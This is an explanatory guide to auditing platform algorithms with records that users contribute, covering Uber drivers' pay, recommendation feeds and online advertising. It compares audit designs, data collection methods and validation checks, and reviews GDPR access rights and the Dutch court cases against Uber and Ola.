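# Auditing platform algorithms with data contributed by users: gig pay, recommendations and online advertising

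## What it means to audit a platform with its users' data

Online platforms use algorithms to set workers' pay, rank what people read and watch, and decide who sees an advertisement. An algorithm audit is a systematic test of how such an algorithm affects the people subject to it. Outside auditors can seldom look inside the company's systems, so many ask drivers, viewers or other users to share their own records.

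Uber's drivers in Britain illustrate why a single person's records are not enough. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, describe what a driver there could and could not know. The fare used to follow distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share of it, first 20% and later 25%. Early in 2023 the company brought in dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay trip by trip, each independently of the other. The driver sees the pay. The app does not show the fare, and Uber bars drivers from asking the passenger about it; Uber's own guidance confirms that trip receipts no longer list it. A driver therefore cannot work out the take rate, the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps, on any given journey. Since December 2024 the app has given a weekly average and nothing finer. (Outside London the terms changed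 again in January 2026, when, as the trade magazine PHTM reports, drivers began to contract directly with their passengers.)

Press reports put Uber's cut on some trips as high as 47%. Uber answered that such figures disappear in the weekly average. It also argued, as the trade site TaxiPoint reported, that comparing one passenger's price with one driver's earnings is an unreliable way to measure what the company keeps over time. Uber is right that single trips are unreliable for this purpose, which is a good reason to pool records. Binns and colleagues assembled records of 1.5 million trips from 258 drivers, enough to follow Uber's cut before and after the change. Passengers have the same difficulty, since each sees only one price. *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, a 2026 Consumer Reports investigation, found that Uber and its competitor Lyft gave different consumers very different prices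 for the same rides.

Pooling data also matters politically. For *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with a drivers' union in Colorado whose transparency bill had failed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had found the platforms' lobbyists more authoritative because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The organisers had screenshots and stories, which platforms often dismiss as cherry-picked. In response, the project pooled data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers.

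### What counts as an audit

The term "audit" comes from research on housing discrimination. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Social scientists later tested employers in a similar way, sending them equivalent résumés, some from an "Emily" and some from a "Lakisha", choosing at random which employer got which, and comparing the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed doing something similar to online platforms. They saw a large difference in that a platform audit targets a single company, which is likely to resist, while a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually.

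Later definitions vary in breadth. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, quote one under which auditors repeatedly query an algorithm and draw conclusions from its output. The Uber study would hardly qualify, because nobody queried the algorithm. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, defines an audit more broadly as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior", which covers both résumé-style experiments and studies of pooled pay records.

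Audits also differ in who carries them out. A company can audit its own algorithm internally, or a third party can audit it externally, either at the company's invitation or without its permission. The Uber study was external and non-consensual in that Uber did not agree to it, although the drivers did.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to cooperate with an external audit every year. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first reports, published in late 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing, under which they inspect documents, interview managers and check that procedures exist. Some relied heavily on what the platforms reported about themselves, and an auditor may also depend financially on the company under audit. What a platform says about itself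 can be poor evidence. Solarova and colleagues cite research on accounts that had never commented on anything, where TikTok still explained 34% of its recommendations with "You commented on similar videos", an error that an auditor would miss by checking only that explanations exist.

### The main designs and what each can see

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs, and Bandy later dropped one of them and added another. The table combines the two lists.

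| Design | What the auditors do | What they can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the platform's source code | Rules, and the order in which they run | Models and settings outside the code; effects on people |
| Scraping | Send repeated queries to a site or data interface | What the platform returns to an anonymous visitor | Results that depend on a user's history |
| Sock puppets | Run fake accounts that differ in a chosen respect | The effect of that difference | Treatment of people with long, untidy histories |
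| Human testers | Recruit people to carry out set tasks | The platform's response to a real person doing the task | What those people meet in ordinary use |
| Users' own records | Collect accounts or data of people's normal use | Real treatment, often over years | Causes, without some further comparison; people who contribute nothing |
| Carrier puppets | Act on the live system, for example by buying advertisements | How the platform distributes them among real users | How it treats other advertisers' campaigns |

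Scraping is the most common method. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 published audits of online platforms. Of these, 87 scraped without simulating a particular user, 48 simulated one, and 32 they classed as crowdsourcing. Ten used the platform's own tools, as a carrier puppet audit does, and all ten studied advertising.

A "crowdsourced audit" can be a study that hires testers or one that draws on users' own data, so readers need to know which kind they are judging. Sandvig and colleagues used "crowdsourced" for the first kind, in which researchers hire people to, say, run the same search from different countries. They put studies of users' own records in a separate category, the "noninvasive user audit", though they thought these might not strictly count as audits. Bandy left that category out and classed some of its studies as crowdsourced. In one, participants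 reviewed the interest profiles that Facebook, Google and other companies held on them and rated only 27% of the listed interests as strongly relevant. They were reporting on their own treatment rather than following a researcher's script. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists the two kinds separately among its six methods for regulators.

### What published code leaves out

Sandvig and colleagues doubted from the start that reading a platform's code would reveal harmful behavior. They argued that no program will contain a line that orders illegal discrimination, and that a harmful pattern may appear only when the program runs on particular data. Few researchers could test this, because hardly any large platform publishes its code. Urman and colleagues found only one code audit among the 176 studies they reviewed, and it examined open-source news apps.

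X, formerly Twitter, is an exception. It released much of its recommendation code in 2023 and a large update in September 2025. Its owner, Elon Musk, said in 2023 that anyone interested would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested the 2025 release in a study that appeared in November 2026. Because the repository has some 615,000 lines, they worked backwards from the finished timeline. They traced each decision to the components that feed it, set aside code that the released pipeline no longer calls, and recorded all 13 places where running code depends on something the release does not contain.

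The ranking step shows how much hangs on them. For each candidate post, a model estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply. The post's base score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

score = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

The release does not include the model that produces the probabilities pᵢ. The code names 30 weights, but they all default to 0.0, and X sets the working values elsewhere. With the published defaults, every post would score zero. An outsider can therefore see which kinds of engagement X predicts, but not which ones raise a post's score.

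X's 2023 code multiplied the score of an author with a paid checkmark by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run. The ranking model still uses the author's verification status, but outsiders cannot see how much it affects the ranking. The 2025 release also contains a layer in which X's language model, Grok, labels posts as spam, low quality or politically left or right, among other things. X did not publish the prompts or the definitions behind the labels. The layer is off by default, so outsiders cannot tell from the code whether X uses it. According to a comment in the code, the political label is only for tracking metrics and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict that, but they could not see what X's unreleased services do with the label.

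Bekavac and Mayer also found that leftover files from 2023 refer to 36 settings that the release does not define. These look like dead ends, but the 2025 pipeline never reaches them, so a less careful audit would have reported on code that X had already retired. X published a separate, rewritten repository in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. Their results describe the 2025 release and may not describe what X runs today. They see code as a guide to where a problem might arise, and they recommend pairing it with studies of what the system shows users.

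### Why auditors want real people's records

Auditors can study that output with fake accounts, which give them more control than any group of volunteers could, but the platform may not treat these accounts as it treats people. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies of the app's main feed. The work took about nine person-months, and the results had changed significantly after three years. An analysis of GDPR data (the personal data that European law lets people demand from a company) also found that in some test scenarios the accounts' explicit actions may have had no effect on the recommendations. If so, those scenarios could not test how the recommender responds to the preferences the accounts were meant to simulate. The "follow" button, for example, did not seem to work on the web version even for accounts that were not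 bots.

AI agents have since made such accounts much easier to run in bulk. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) planned 1,120 of them, 80 for each of 14 invented personas. Verification checks at sign-up stopped about a quarter, and the remaining 826 produced 9,733 days of use, or about 12 days per account. By contrast, a real user may have given the same platform ten years of likes, pauses and searches.

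Contributed records show what the platform did to a real user, including any personalisation built up over years of use. They can also include data that the user never sees on screen. The drivers in the Uber study obtained their data through access requests, which are legal demands that a company hand over the personal data it holds on someone. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files, many drawn from Uber's internal systems. For some questions, contributed data has no substitute, because a fake driver would still need a licence, a car and a paying passenger.

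Sandvig and colleagues distrusted users' accounts of what had happened to them, because people misremember and shade their answers. They noted that self-reports in some surveys had proved wrong as much as half the time. Collecting data automatically largely removes that problem, but two others remain whatever the technique. Contributors select themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways that affect the result. Their own behaviour also affects how the platform treats them, so auditors cannot tell from a record of what someone received how much of it was due to the algorithm.

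### Faults that users find themselves

Users sometimes audit platforms without a researcher's involvement. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) gave that name to cases in which people notice harmful algorithmic behaviour during ordinary use, then investigate and publicise it on their own initiative. Its best-known example is Twitter's picture-cropping tool. In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, posted a photograph of himself and a Black colleague, and the preview kept favouring Madland, even after he flipped the image. Other users placed Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a tall picture, swapped them round, and got McConnell each time. Twitter had tested the tool for bias before using it. The company apologised and, as Li and colleagues recount, removed the algorithm in May 2021.

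Shen and colleagues argue that users catch problems specialists overlook because users encounter the system in situations nobody thought to test. They mention a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning software, then learned after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

The Twitter case differs from an audit of contributed records in who designed the test and what it can establish. People posted pictures that showed the fault rather than drawing a sample, which is enough to prove that the fault exists but gives little idea of how often it occurs. Li and colleagues analysed tweets from four such episodes and concluded that spreading the word and expressing outrage seemed especially important in getting a response. An audit of contributed records, by contrast, needs a question fixed in advance, comparable data from every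 contributor and a defined measure. Still, the two kinds of audit are often connected. The Colorado study chose to measure the take rate because union members kept hearing from passengers who had paid far more than the driver received.

### Pay, recommendations and advertising

Auditors have used users' data mainly in three fields. In gig work, they typically ask how much of the customer's payment reaches the worker, and whether a new pay formula has reduced it. This field is small, and the review by Urman and colleagues has no category for it.

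Recommendation systems have drawn far more attention, accounting for 55 of the 176 studies in that review. Bandy's example of a typical question is whether YouTube's algorithm elevates extremist videos. To answer it, auditors need a record of exposure, meaning what the platform showed a person, which can differ greatly from what that person clicked on or searched for.

Another 20 studies cover advertising. The advertiser picks an audience (ad targeting), and the platform then decides which people in that audience see the advertisement (ad delivery). In one study that Bandy reviewed, advertisements for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men, even though their settings were gender-neutral. An auditor therefore needs to determine whom the platform picked from the advertiser's audience.

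## Ways of collecting data from users

Auditors collect data from users in five main ways. Contributors can send screenshots, demand their records from the company, download a ready-made export, link their account to an outside service, or install software that records what appears on their screen.

The collection method determines much of what an audit can find. With access requests, exports and linked accounts, the company decides which fields the data include. Its files may go back years, but they mostly list what people did, such as trips completed or videos watched, and contain little about what the platform offered that people passed over. Software that records the screen lets the auditor decide what to keep, including posts the person scrolled past. But it captures nothing from before it was installed, and many of these tools run only on desktop computers, while people use gig apps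 and much of social media on their phones.

### Screenshots read by software

A gig worker's app usually shows what each job paid, so a screenshot of that screen is a pay record. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe a tool they built to collect these screenshots from people who deliver for Shipt, a US company owned by the retailer Target. Workers texted the screenshots to a chatbot, software read the figures, and the tool pooled them. In the summer of 2020, 140 workers contributed.

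Collecting screenshots requires no legal right to the data, no new app and no cooperation from the company, and it works on any phone. Workers can capture records as far back as the app lets them scroll, but each screen needs its own image. The auditor gets only the fields the app displays, which for Uber drivers do not include the passenger's fare. Errors usually occur when software reads the images, because it can drop a digit or skip a line. The Shipt audit had to deal with errors of this kind.

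Screenshots also work badly for anything that disappears quickly. Members of the Colorado drivers' union were interested in the bonuses and job offers that platforms show them. Calacci and colleagues report that an offer expires after 15 to 30 seconds and often arrives while the driver is on the road, so capturing offers by hand would have been laborious and possibly dangerous. The project measured completed trips instead.

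Some researchers ask participants for the usage figures recorded by their phones, in Screen Time on iPhones or Digital Wellbeing on Android. In *What is the best way of collecting data donations?*, Asensio, Bosch and Roberts (2025) tested how feasible it is to collect these figures during an online survey. Wedel rates the effort for participants as moderate in a 2026 methods article. The figures cover every app on the phone but give only totals, such as the time someone spent in an app over the past week.

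### Access requests

An access request takes more organising but can yield far more detail. In the British Uber study, each driver signed an affidavit that allowed Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit representing gig workers, to make the request and receive the reply. European law gives the company a month to answer. A typical reply included about 35 data tables, which made little sense without cleaning.

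Binns and colleagues wrote a program to reformat and join the tables. They ran it in Worker Info Exchange's office, on a dedicated laptop that only a senior member of staff could use. Before any data went to the university, another program removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code that Worker Info Exchange, but not the researchers, could trace back to the driver. Drivers only had to give a signature and wait. The pooled trips went back to 2016.

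The main risk is that the company replies late, incompletely or not at all. Calacci and colleagues write that platforms hampered Worker Info Exchange's efforts by not complying. In a 2021 court case, Uber said drivers might not be able to receive their full GPS history because of other people's privacy. Calacci and Pentland write that drivers could have collected the same data themselves.

They also object that a company's records reflect management's view of the work, even when auditors pool many of them. Uber's measure of working time, for example, starts when the driver accepts a job and ends at drop-off, so it excludes time spent waiting for a job. Binns and colleagues could work around this because the files also let them calculate how long drivers had been on standby. The objection is stronger where the company never recorded a field or refuses to release it, because auditors can't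 recover the missing data by recombining the rest.

### Data exports

Large platforms have automated much of the process of giving users their data. A user requests a copy in the settings, waits while the platform prepares it, downloads the file and uploads it to the researchers' website. Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024), in *Fulfilling data access obligations*, discuss how platforms could make such donations easier. Exports cover past activity in the mobile app as well as on the website, but the platform chooses which fields to include and how far back the data goes.

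Those choices differ a great deal even between similar services. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) compared late-2024 exports from YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. The table shows what each watch history contained.

| | YouTube | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Life of the account | Up to two weeks | About six months |
| Time of viewing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
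| Link to the content | Yes | No | Yes |
| Title | Yes | No | No |
| Name of the author | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advertisements marked as such | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three exports showed how long a person spent on the platform each day or why a particular advertisement appeared. A watch history also records only part of what a platform showed a person. YouTube's lists the videos a person opened but not the thumbnails displayed beside them.

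The viewing history in a TikTok data download is little more than a list of links and times, so auditors have to look up what each video was. In *Augmenting Data Download Packages*, Wedel, Ohme and Araujo propose adding video metadata and survey answers to the donated file as a standard step. It is best to look up the videos soon after the donation, because auditors can't look up a video once its author has deleted it.

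### Extracting fields on the contributor's device

An export can also contain private messages, a login history and other data the researchers don't need. Local processing prevents the researchers from receiving this data. They write a script that extracts only the fields they need. When the contributor selects the export, the donation page runs the script on the contributor's own device and displays the extracted rows. The contributor can search the rows, delete some, and then press a button to send only the remaining rows to the researchers.

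*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to OSD2F, an open-source data donation framework published in 2022, and to a related proposal from the same year. Port, released in 2023, turned that proposal into a general tool that researchers can configure for different platforms. Another tool, the Data Donation Module, also filters files in the browser and can link them to a questionnaire.

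How much of the data to filter out depends on the research question. Dona, a tool for donating chats, sends researchers message times, message lengths and anonymised identifiers, but no text. Researchers can use this data to measure how evenly people contribute to a conversation but, as Zhao and colleagues point out, not to tell support from hostility.

Because local processing leaves the original files with the contributors, auditors cannot go back for a column they forgot or rerun a corrected script. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a German panel study that used Port. Facebook changed the structure of its export during the fieldwork, and the script could no longer extract meaningful data from an unknown number of donations. A simple precaution is to download a fresh export from a team member's account every few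 days, run the script on it, and set the donation page to report any file that produces no rows.

### How complete and accurate exports are

Karnam and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of researchers who had used exports were concerned about their reliability. To test the exports, they ran an automated account on each platform in a desktop browser, for about 30 sessions between October and December 2024. In every session the account watched 20 to 25 short videos for 15 to 60 seconds each and liked some of them at random, while software logged the browser's traffic. They then requested the exports and compared them with the log.

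TikTok's export contained every view and every like, and YouTube's contained 99.5% of the logged activity. Instagram's was complete for the home feed, but for Reels, the short-video feed, it included the account's likes and omitted every video watched. Relying on Instagram's watch history alone would therefore greatly underestimate how much a frequent Reels viewer had watched.

Entries also disappeared between requests on Instagram and YouTube, though not on TikTok. Instagram's like history lost 6% of its entries between two requests a week apart. On YouTube, where the requests were a month apart, 12% of the entries in the first export were missing from the third. Nearly 62% of the missing entries were advertisements, and the rest were videos no longer on the platform. An advertising audit that relies on old YouTube histories will therefore undercount the advertisements people saw.

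These results come from one account per platform, used in a desktop browser rather than the phone app, so they are good evidence that TikTok's export can be complete but weaker evidence that every user's is. When Karnam and colleagues collected exports from real users, the length of TikTok's varied. Among 49 people who had used the app for at least 450 days, some received about 180 days of history and others about 455, even when they lived in the same country (Germany or France). Instagram gave some people about 6 days and others about 13. The German panel study later found that exports usually covered three months for TikTok and seven days for Instagram.

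Donated files can also be missing whole lists. For *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), 100 people donated TikTok files covering between 170 and 450 days. Only 66 of the files contained a list of likes, and only 54 contained a list of shares. A missing list of likes may mean that the person never liked anything, or that TikTok left the list out. Auditors should not record a missing list as zero until they know why it is missing.

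### How many people complete a donation

Many people who agree to donate data never do. In *Do you have two minutes to talk about your data*, Keusch and colleagues (2024) asked more than 900 Facebook users in Germany whether they would donate their data. About 80% were willing, but only a third of those succeeded in donating, roughly 27% of everyone asked.

The German panel study, which covered four platforms, did worse. It offered 5 euros for the first donation and 3 euros for each further one, and people could complete the accompanying survey without donating. Of 2,318 eligible participants, 12.8% donated data from at least one platform. Rates by platform ranged from 5.8% among TikTok users to 8.2% among Instagram users. When asked again six months later, 14.0% of the remaining participants donated, but 68% of the original donors did not. The researchers consider these figures conservative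 because the payment was small and people could choose freely which platforms to donate from.

In the first round, 13.5% of donors also used the option to delete data, and those who did tended to delete a lot. People who edited a list in their Facebook data, for instance, deleted about 80% of it on average. They mostly removed comments, searches and the names of accounts they followed. Nobody deleted anything from their TikTok watch history, perhaps because a column of links reveals little at first glance. Deletion would thus have removed almost nothing from an audit of TikTok's recommendations, but much more from a study of what people search for.

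Researchers disagree somewhat about why people drop out. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 survey participants to donate their TikTok data. Of these, 430 signed up, but 203 of them never returned, leaving at most 14% of the people invited. The study gives privacy worries as the most likely explanation for the losses.

*How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned Facebook and Instagram users to request either their entire account history or the default of one year. Those asked for the entire history were less likely to finish. The study suggests this is probably because larger files take the platform longer to deliver, so more people lose interest or forget. Random assignment gives strong evidence that asking for more history lowered completion, but the explanation is still an interpretation.

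Auditors should request the shortest period that answers their question. An audit of a change in the algorithm needs data from before and after the change, which may require the full history. The period can also change what a field means. For example, a list of the pages someone follows might contain only those they started following in the past year.

### Account linking

Contributors who link an account do not have to handle any files. In the Colorado project, drivers opened a web page, agreed to share data and connected their Uber accounts through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll records for gig workers. Argyle then fetched each driver's history and updated it daily. The project began in 2023, but its trip records go back to January 2017 and include the price the passenger paid.

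The weakness of this channel is that auditors can only analyse the data that the intermediary can fetch. When Calacci and colleagues built their tool, Argyle's data from Lyft did not include the prices passengers paid, so they had to leave Lyft out. Drivers must also trust two organisations with their records instead of one. Calacci and colleagues saw a risk that Argyle would resell access to the data, and they planned to develop their own way to collect it.

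### Browser extensions and phone screen capture

A browser extension is a small program that can read each page as the browser displays it. The contributor installs it once and then browses as usual. The extension copies what the auditors specify, such as every advertisement or every recommended video and its position on the page, and sends it to their server. In *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems*, Wu and Xian (2024) proposed an extension that would record what a person views together with their clicks, likes, shares and follows. They had not yet tested the design with users when they published it.

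Extensions break when a platform rearranges its pages, so someone has to keep repairing them. They also miss nearly everything people do on their phones. *Imagining, Studying and Realising A Less Harmful App Ecosystem* (2022) noted that researchers often studied desktop use because phones had no ready-made extension system. The Australian Ad Observatory recruited more than 1,900 volunteers to collect the advertisements they saw on Facebook. Its tool worked only on desktop and laptop computers, according to *The Australian Ad Observatory Project*, a page by ADM+S, the research centre behind it.

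The centre has since developed a phone app, described in ADM+S's *The Mobile Observation Ad Toolkit*. The contributor installs it on an Android phone, where it records the screen. It uses Android's accessibility service to detect which app is open, and discards recordings of anything other than Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It then uses image analysis to find the advertisements and saves them to an album. The contributor can delete any of the images before sending the rest. In a study of alcohol advertising, participants were to run the app for two weeks and give an interview, for which they received $100.

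The Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026) reports a larger trial of the toolkit during the 2025 Australian federal election. Volunteers in key electorates ran it in the weeks before the vote and collected more than 22,000 advertisements. This gave researchers a record of the advertisements people saw inside mobile apps, which neither a desktop extension nor TikTok's export could have supplied.

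The toolkit keeps only advertisements, so researchers cannot use it to study how a platform ranks ordinary posts. It runs only on Android, which excludes iPhone users, who made up more than half of the participants in the TikTok addiction study. Other projects collect a wider range of material. *Crepe* (2024) is a mobile tool that uses graph queries to locate particular data on the screen. In the United States, the National Internet Observatory's *FAQ* describes a panel whose members let researchers record their computers, tablets and phones. The Observatory's browser extension also takes snapshots of the web pages they visit.

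### Checking the records before using them

However they collect data, auditors should first test the method on records whose contents they already know. Karnam and colleagues had their browser log as a reference. In the Colorado project, two members of the team took several Uber rides together, one as driver and one as passenger, and confirmed that Argyle's figures matched what both had seen in the app. To test a screen-capture tool, a volunteer could scroll for ten minutes while someone else counts the advertisements by hand.

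Two measures are useful for the comparison. If A is the set of events in the log and B the set in the platform's record, then

completeness = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Completeness is the share of known events that appear in the record. Jaccard similarity also falls when the record contains events that never happened. Suppose the log has 200 views and the export contains 199 of them plus 11 that are not in the log. Completeness is 99.5%, but the Jaccard similarity is 199/211, or about 94%. Auditors should match events by time as well as item, and allow for small differences in the recorded times. In the tests by Karnam and colleagues, TikTok's and YouTube's times were within about five seconds of the log, while Instagram's differed by up to a minute.

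A field's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. Plotting each field's monthly median for every contributor can help to detect this. If the median jumps on the same date for many contributors, the platform has changed either its behaviour or how it records the data, and a second source can help to show which. Binns and colleagues compared Uber's files with drivers' weekly earnings reports and Uber's own guide to the data, then asked drivers and organisers whether their interpretation made sense. If trip payments in the file still add up to the amount on the weekly report, a sudden drop in pay is probably real. This check matters most for data covering long periods, and the fields in Uber's files changed over the years.

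Missing periods are harder to spot, because a gap looks like a quiet week. Auditors can count each contributor's entries per day and ask about any long silence. They can also request the same data twice, a few weeks apart, and calculate what share of the earlier file's entries also appear in the later one, counting only dates that both files should cover. Another check is to compare lists within a single export. Someone who liked a video had presumably seen it, so a like with no matching view suggests a gap in the watch history. This check would have exposed Instagram's missing Reels without a bot. Once auditors know which days each file covers, they should compare contributors only over the days their files have in common.

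### Matching the channel to the question

| Audit question | Channel to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Did a new formula reduce workers' pay? | Access requests; screenshots where workers have no right of access | Whether the records reach back before the change |
| What share of the fare does the platform keep? | Access requests or account linking | Whether the customer's price is in the data |
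| Which job offers does the app show drivers? | Access requests, if the company releases its log of offers | Whether the log includes offers that drivers declined |
| What has a person watched in recent months? | Data exports | Days covered, missing feeds and videos since deleted |
| What did the platform recommend that the person ignored? | Browser extensions on desktop; screen capture on phones | Whether the tool keeps ordinary posts as well as advertisements |
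| Which advertisements appear in people's mobile apps? | Phone screen capture | How many the image analysis misses, and who is left out for lack of an Android phone |
| Which interests has the platform inferred about a person? | Data exports from TikTok or Instagram; an access request elsewhere | When the platform drew up the list |
| How much time do people spend in each app? | Screenshots of the phone's usage counters | Use on other devices, which the counters may miss |

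## Legal access to the data and company resistance

Companies sometimes refuse to hand over the records an audit needs or try to stop outsiders from collecting them. In Europe, auditors can respond with a legal claim because data protection law backs their contributors' access requests. Most auditors in the United States have no such claim and rely on what contributors agree to share. Even then, the platform may accuse the auditors of breaking its rules.

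### Three rights under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Three of the GDPR's articles matter most to auditors.

| Article | What a person can demand | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (access) | A copy of their personal data and, for decisions covered by Article 22, meaningful information about the logic involved | The copy must not harm other people's rights, such as a passenger's privacy |
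| 20 (portability) | The data they provided, in a machine-readable format that they can pass to another organisation | Applies only where the company relies on consent or a contract; leaves out what the company inferred |
| 22 (automated decisions) | Freedom from solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects | Exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, usually with a right to human review |

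A company must answer a request for free, and it can extend the one-month deadline by two months if the request is complex. It may refuse a request or charge a fee if it can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive".

Article 15 of the GDPR is usually a better choice for audits than Article 20, because it covers both the data a person provided and the data a company calculated about them. Under Article 20, contributors could have their data sent straight to the auditor, but only the data they provided. European regulators count a driver's location history as provided, but not a score the company has calculated, such as the likelihood that the driver is committing fraud.

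Together, Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR require a company to explain the logic of a decision if it was solely automated and had serious effects. A company that doesn't want to explain its algorithm therefore has a reason to argue that a human took part, as Uber did in the Dutch cases.

### Pooling individual requests

These rights belong to individuals, but one person's file seldom shows how an algorithm treats people in general. Perrig (2023), in *Confronting algorithmic management using subject access requests*, studied food couriers in western Switzerland, where the law gives a similar right of access. The couriers' files contained a profile, with figures such as customer rating and average trip time, and a log of the courier's position and the time at each change of status, such as "en route" or "idle". Perrig compared files and interviewed managers, and could tell what the platforms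 measured but not how their algorithms used those measurements.

In a log that Perrig reconstructed as an example, a courier finishes a delivery and then waits 16 minutes before setting off again. The log doesn't show whether the area had no orders or the platform gave orders to couriers with better ratings. To find out, an auditor would need the logs of other couriers who were nearby at the time. Similarly, a driver whose income falls after a new pay formula comes in may also have changed hours or neighbourhoods, and an auditor would need records from many drivers to separate the effect of the formula from the effect of those changes.

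Access requests may yield little usable data. Perrig told ten couriers about the right of access. Six requested their data, and four received and shared it. Data from four couriers was enough to learn what the files contained, but not to measure how the platforms treated couriers overall.

Pooling therefore needs an organisation to recruit people and chase replies. James Farrar, an Uber driver and union official, founded Worker Info Exchange to do this, and it made the requests for the British Uber study. Responsible Data's *Data rights for workers in the gig economy* (2019) describes a legal obstacle the organisation faced. Britain had chosen not to adopt Article 80(2) of the GDPR, which allows non-profits to bring complaints without a mandate from each person affected. If Uber ignored every driver's request, Worker Info Exchange could not file one complaint for all of them.

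### The Dutch cases against Uber and Ola

Farrar and three other British drivers spent almost a year asking Uber for their GPS records and the total time they had spent on the platform, so that they could calculate their hourly pay. They sued in March 2019. British drivers later took their claims to Amsterdam because Uber's European operation is based in the Netherlands. In a 2022 interview with Brave New Europe, *The legal battle for Uber drivers' data rights*, their lawyer, Anton Ekker, called the cases simple access requests that had become "a huge thing" because the companies resisted so much.

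The Amsterdam district court decided four cases in 2021. In two of them, drivers sought data from Uber and from Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. The third concerned drivers whom Uber had locked out of the app for alleged fraud, and the fourth concerned Uber's facial recognition checks. Uber did not appear in the fourth case, so the drivers won by default and received about €100,000 in total.

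The other three had mixed results. The court accepted Uber's argument that its staff had been involved in decisions about drivers, so Uber did not have to explain the logic behind them. In the Ola case, however, it classed an algorithm's decision as automated under Article 22, apparently for the first time. Drivers had also used Article 20 to ask for data that Worker Info Exchange could compare across drivers, and Uber disputed how far that right went.

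Uber's broader objection was that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted evidence for a dispute over their employment status. This argument could have ruled out most audits of this kind. The court rejected it, finding that a request was not abusive just because the driver had another use for the data.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola to disclose specified personal data and to give meaningful information about certain automated systems (Turki, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, 2026). In the lock-out case, it found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement in the decisions about three of the four drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The court considered the reviews merely symbolic, according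 to a record kept by the EU research agency Eurofound (*Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). It also refused to let Uber withhold information needed to explain the decisions by citing trade secrets.

Companies can still cite trade secrets in other cases. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an automated credit check in Austria, that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If the company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. An auditor can therefore expect an explanation of how a pay system used a driver's data, but probably not the system's source code.

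Uber did not fully comply even after losing in court. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. According to Eurofound, the case arose from the automated dismissal of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK. The penalty was large for a case about so few people but small relative to Uber's revenue that year, which was about $37 billion.

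In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million, partly for making it needlessly complicated for drivers to request their data. More than 170 French drivers had complained. Brahim Ben Ali, a French former driver, says in Swissinfo's *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland*, published in October 2026, that Uber denied his data requests or met them only in part. His union then partnered with PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers exercise their data rights.

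### The proposal to restrict access requests

EU legislation may revive the objection that Uber lost in 2021. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abused the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as quoted in Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*. Drivers who ask how Uber sets their pay are checking how it uses their data, but they may also be preparing a pay claim, and Uber could argue that the claim is their real purpose.

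Under present law, a company cannot refuse a request for data just because the person has a purpose other than data protection. The Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that a dental patient could demand a free first copy of the treatment records even if the aim was to bring a claim against the dentist. Companies can already refuse some abusive requests, though. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (March 2026) concerned a man in Austria who signed up for a German optician's newsletter and requested his data 13 days later. The court held that a company may refuse a request made solely to claim compensation later. Even a first request can be abusive, but the company has to demonstrate abusive intent, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *When does a first DSAR become excessive*.

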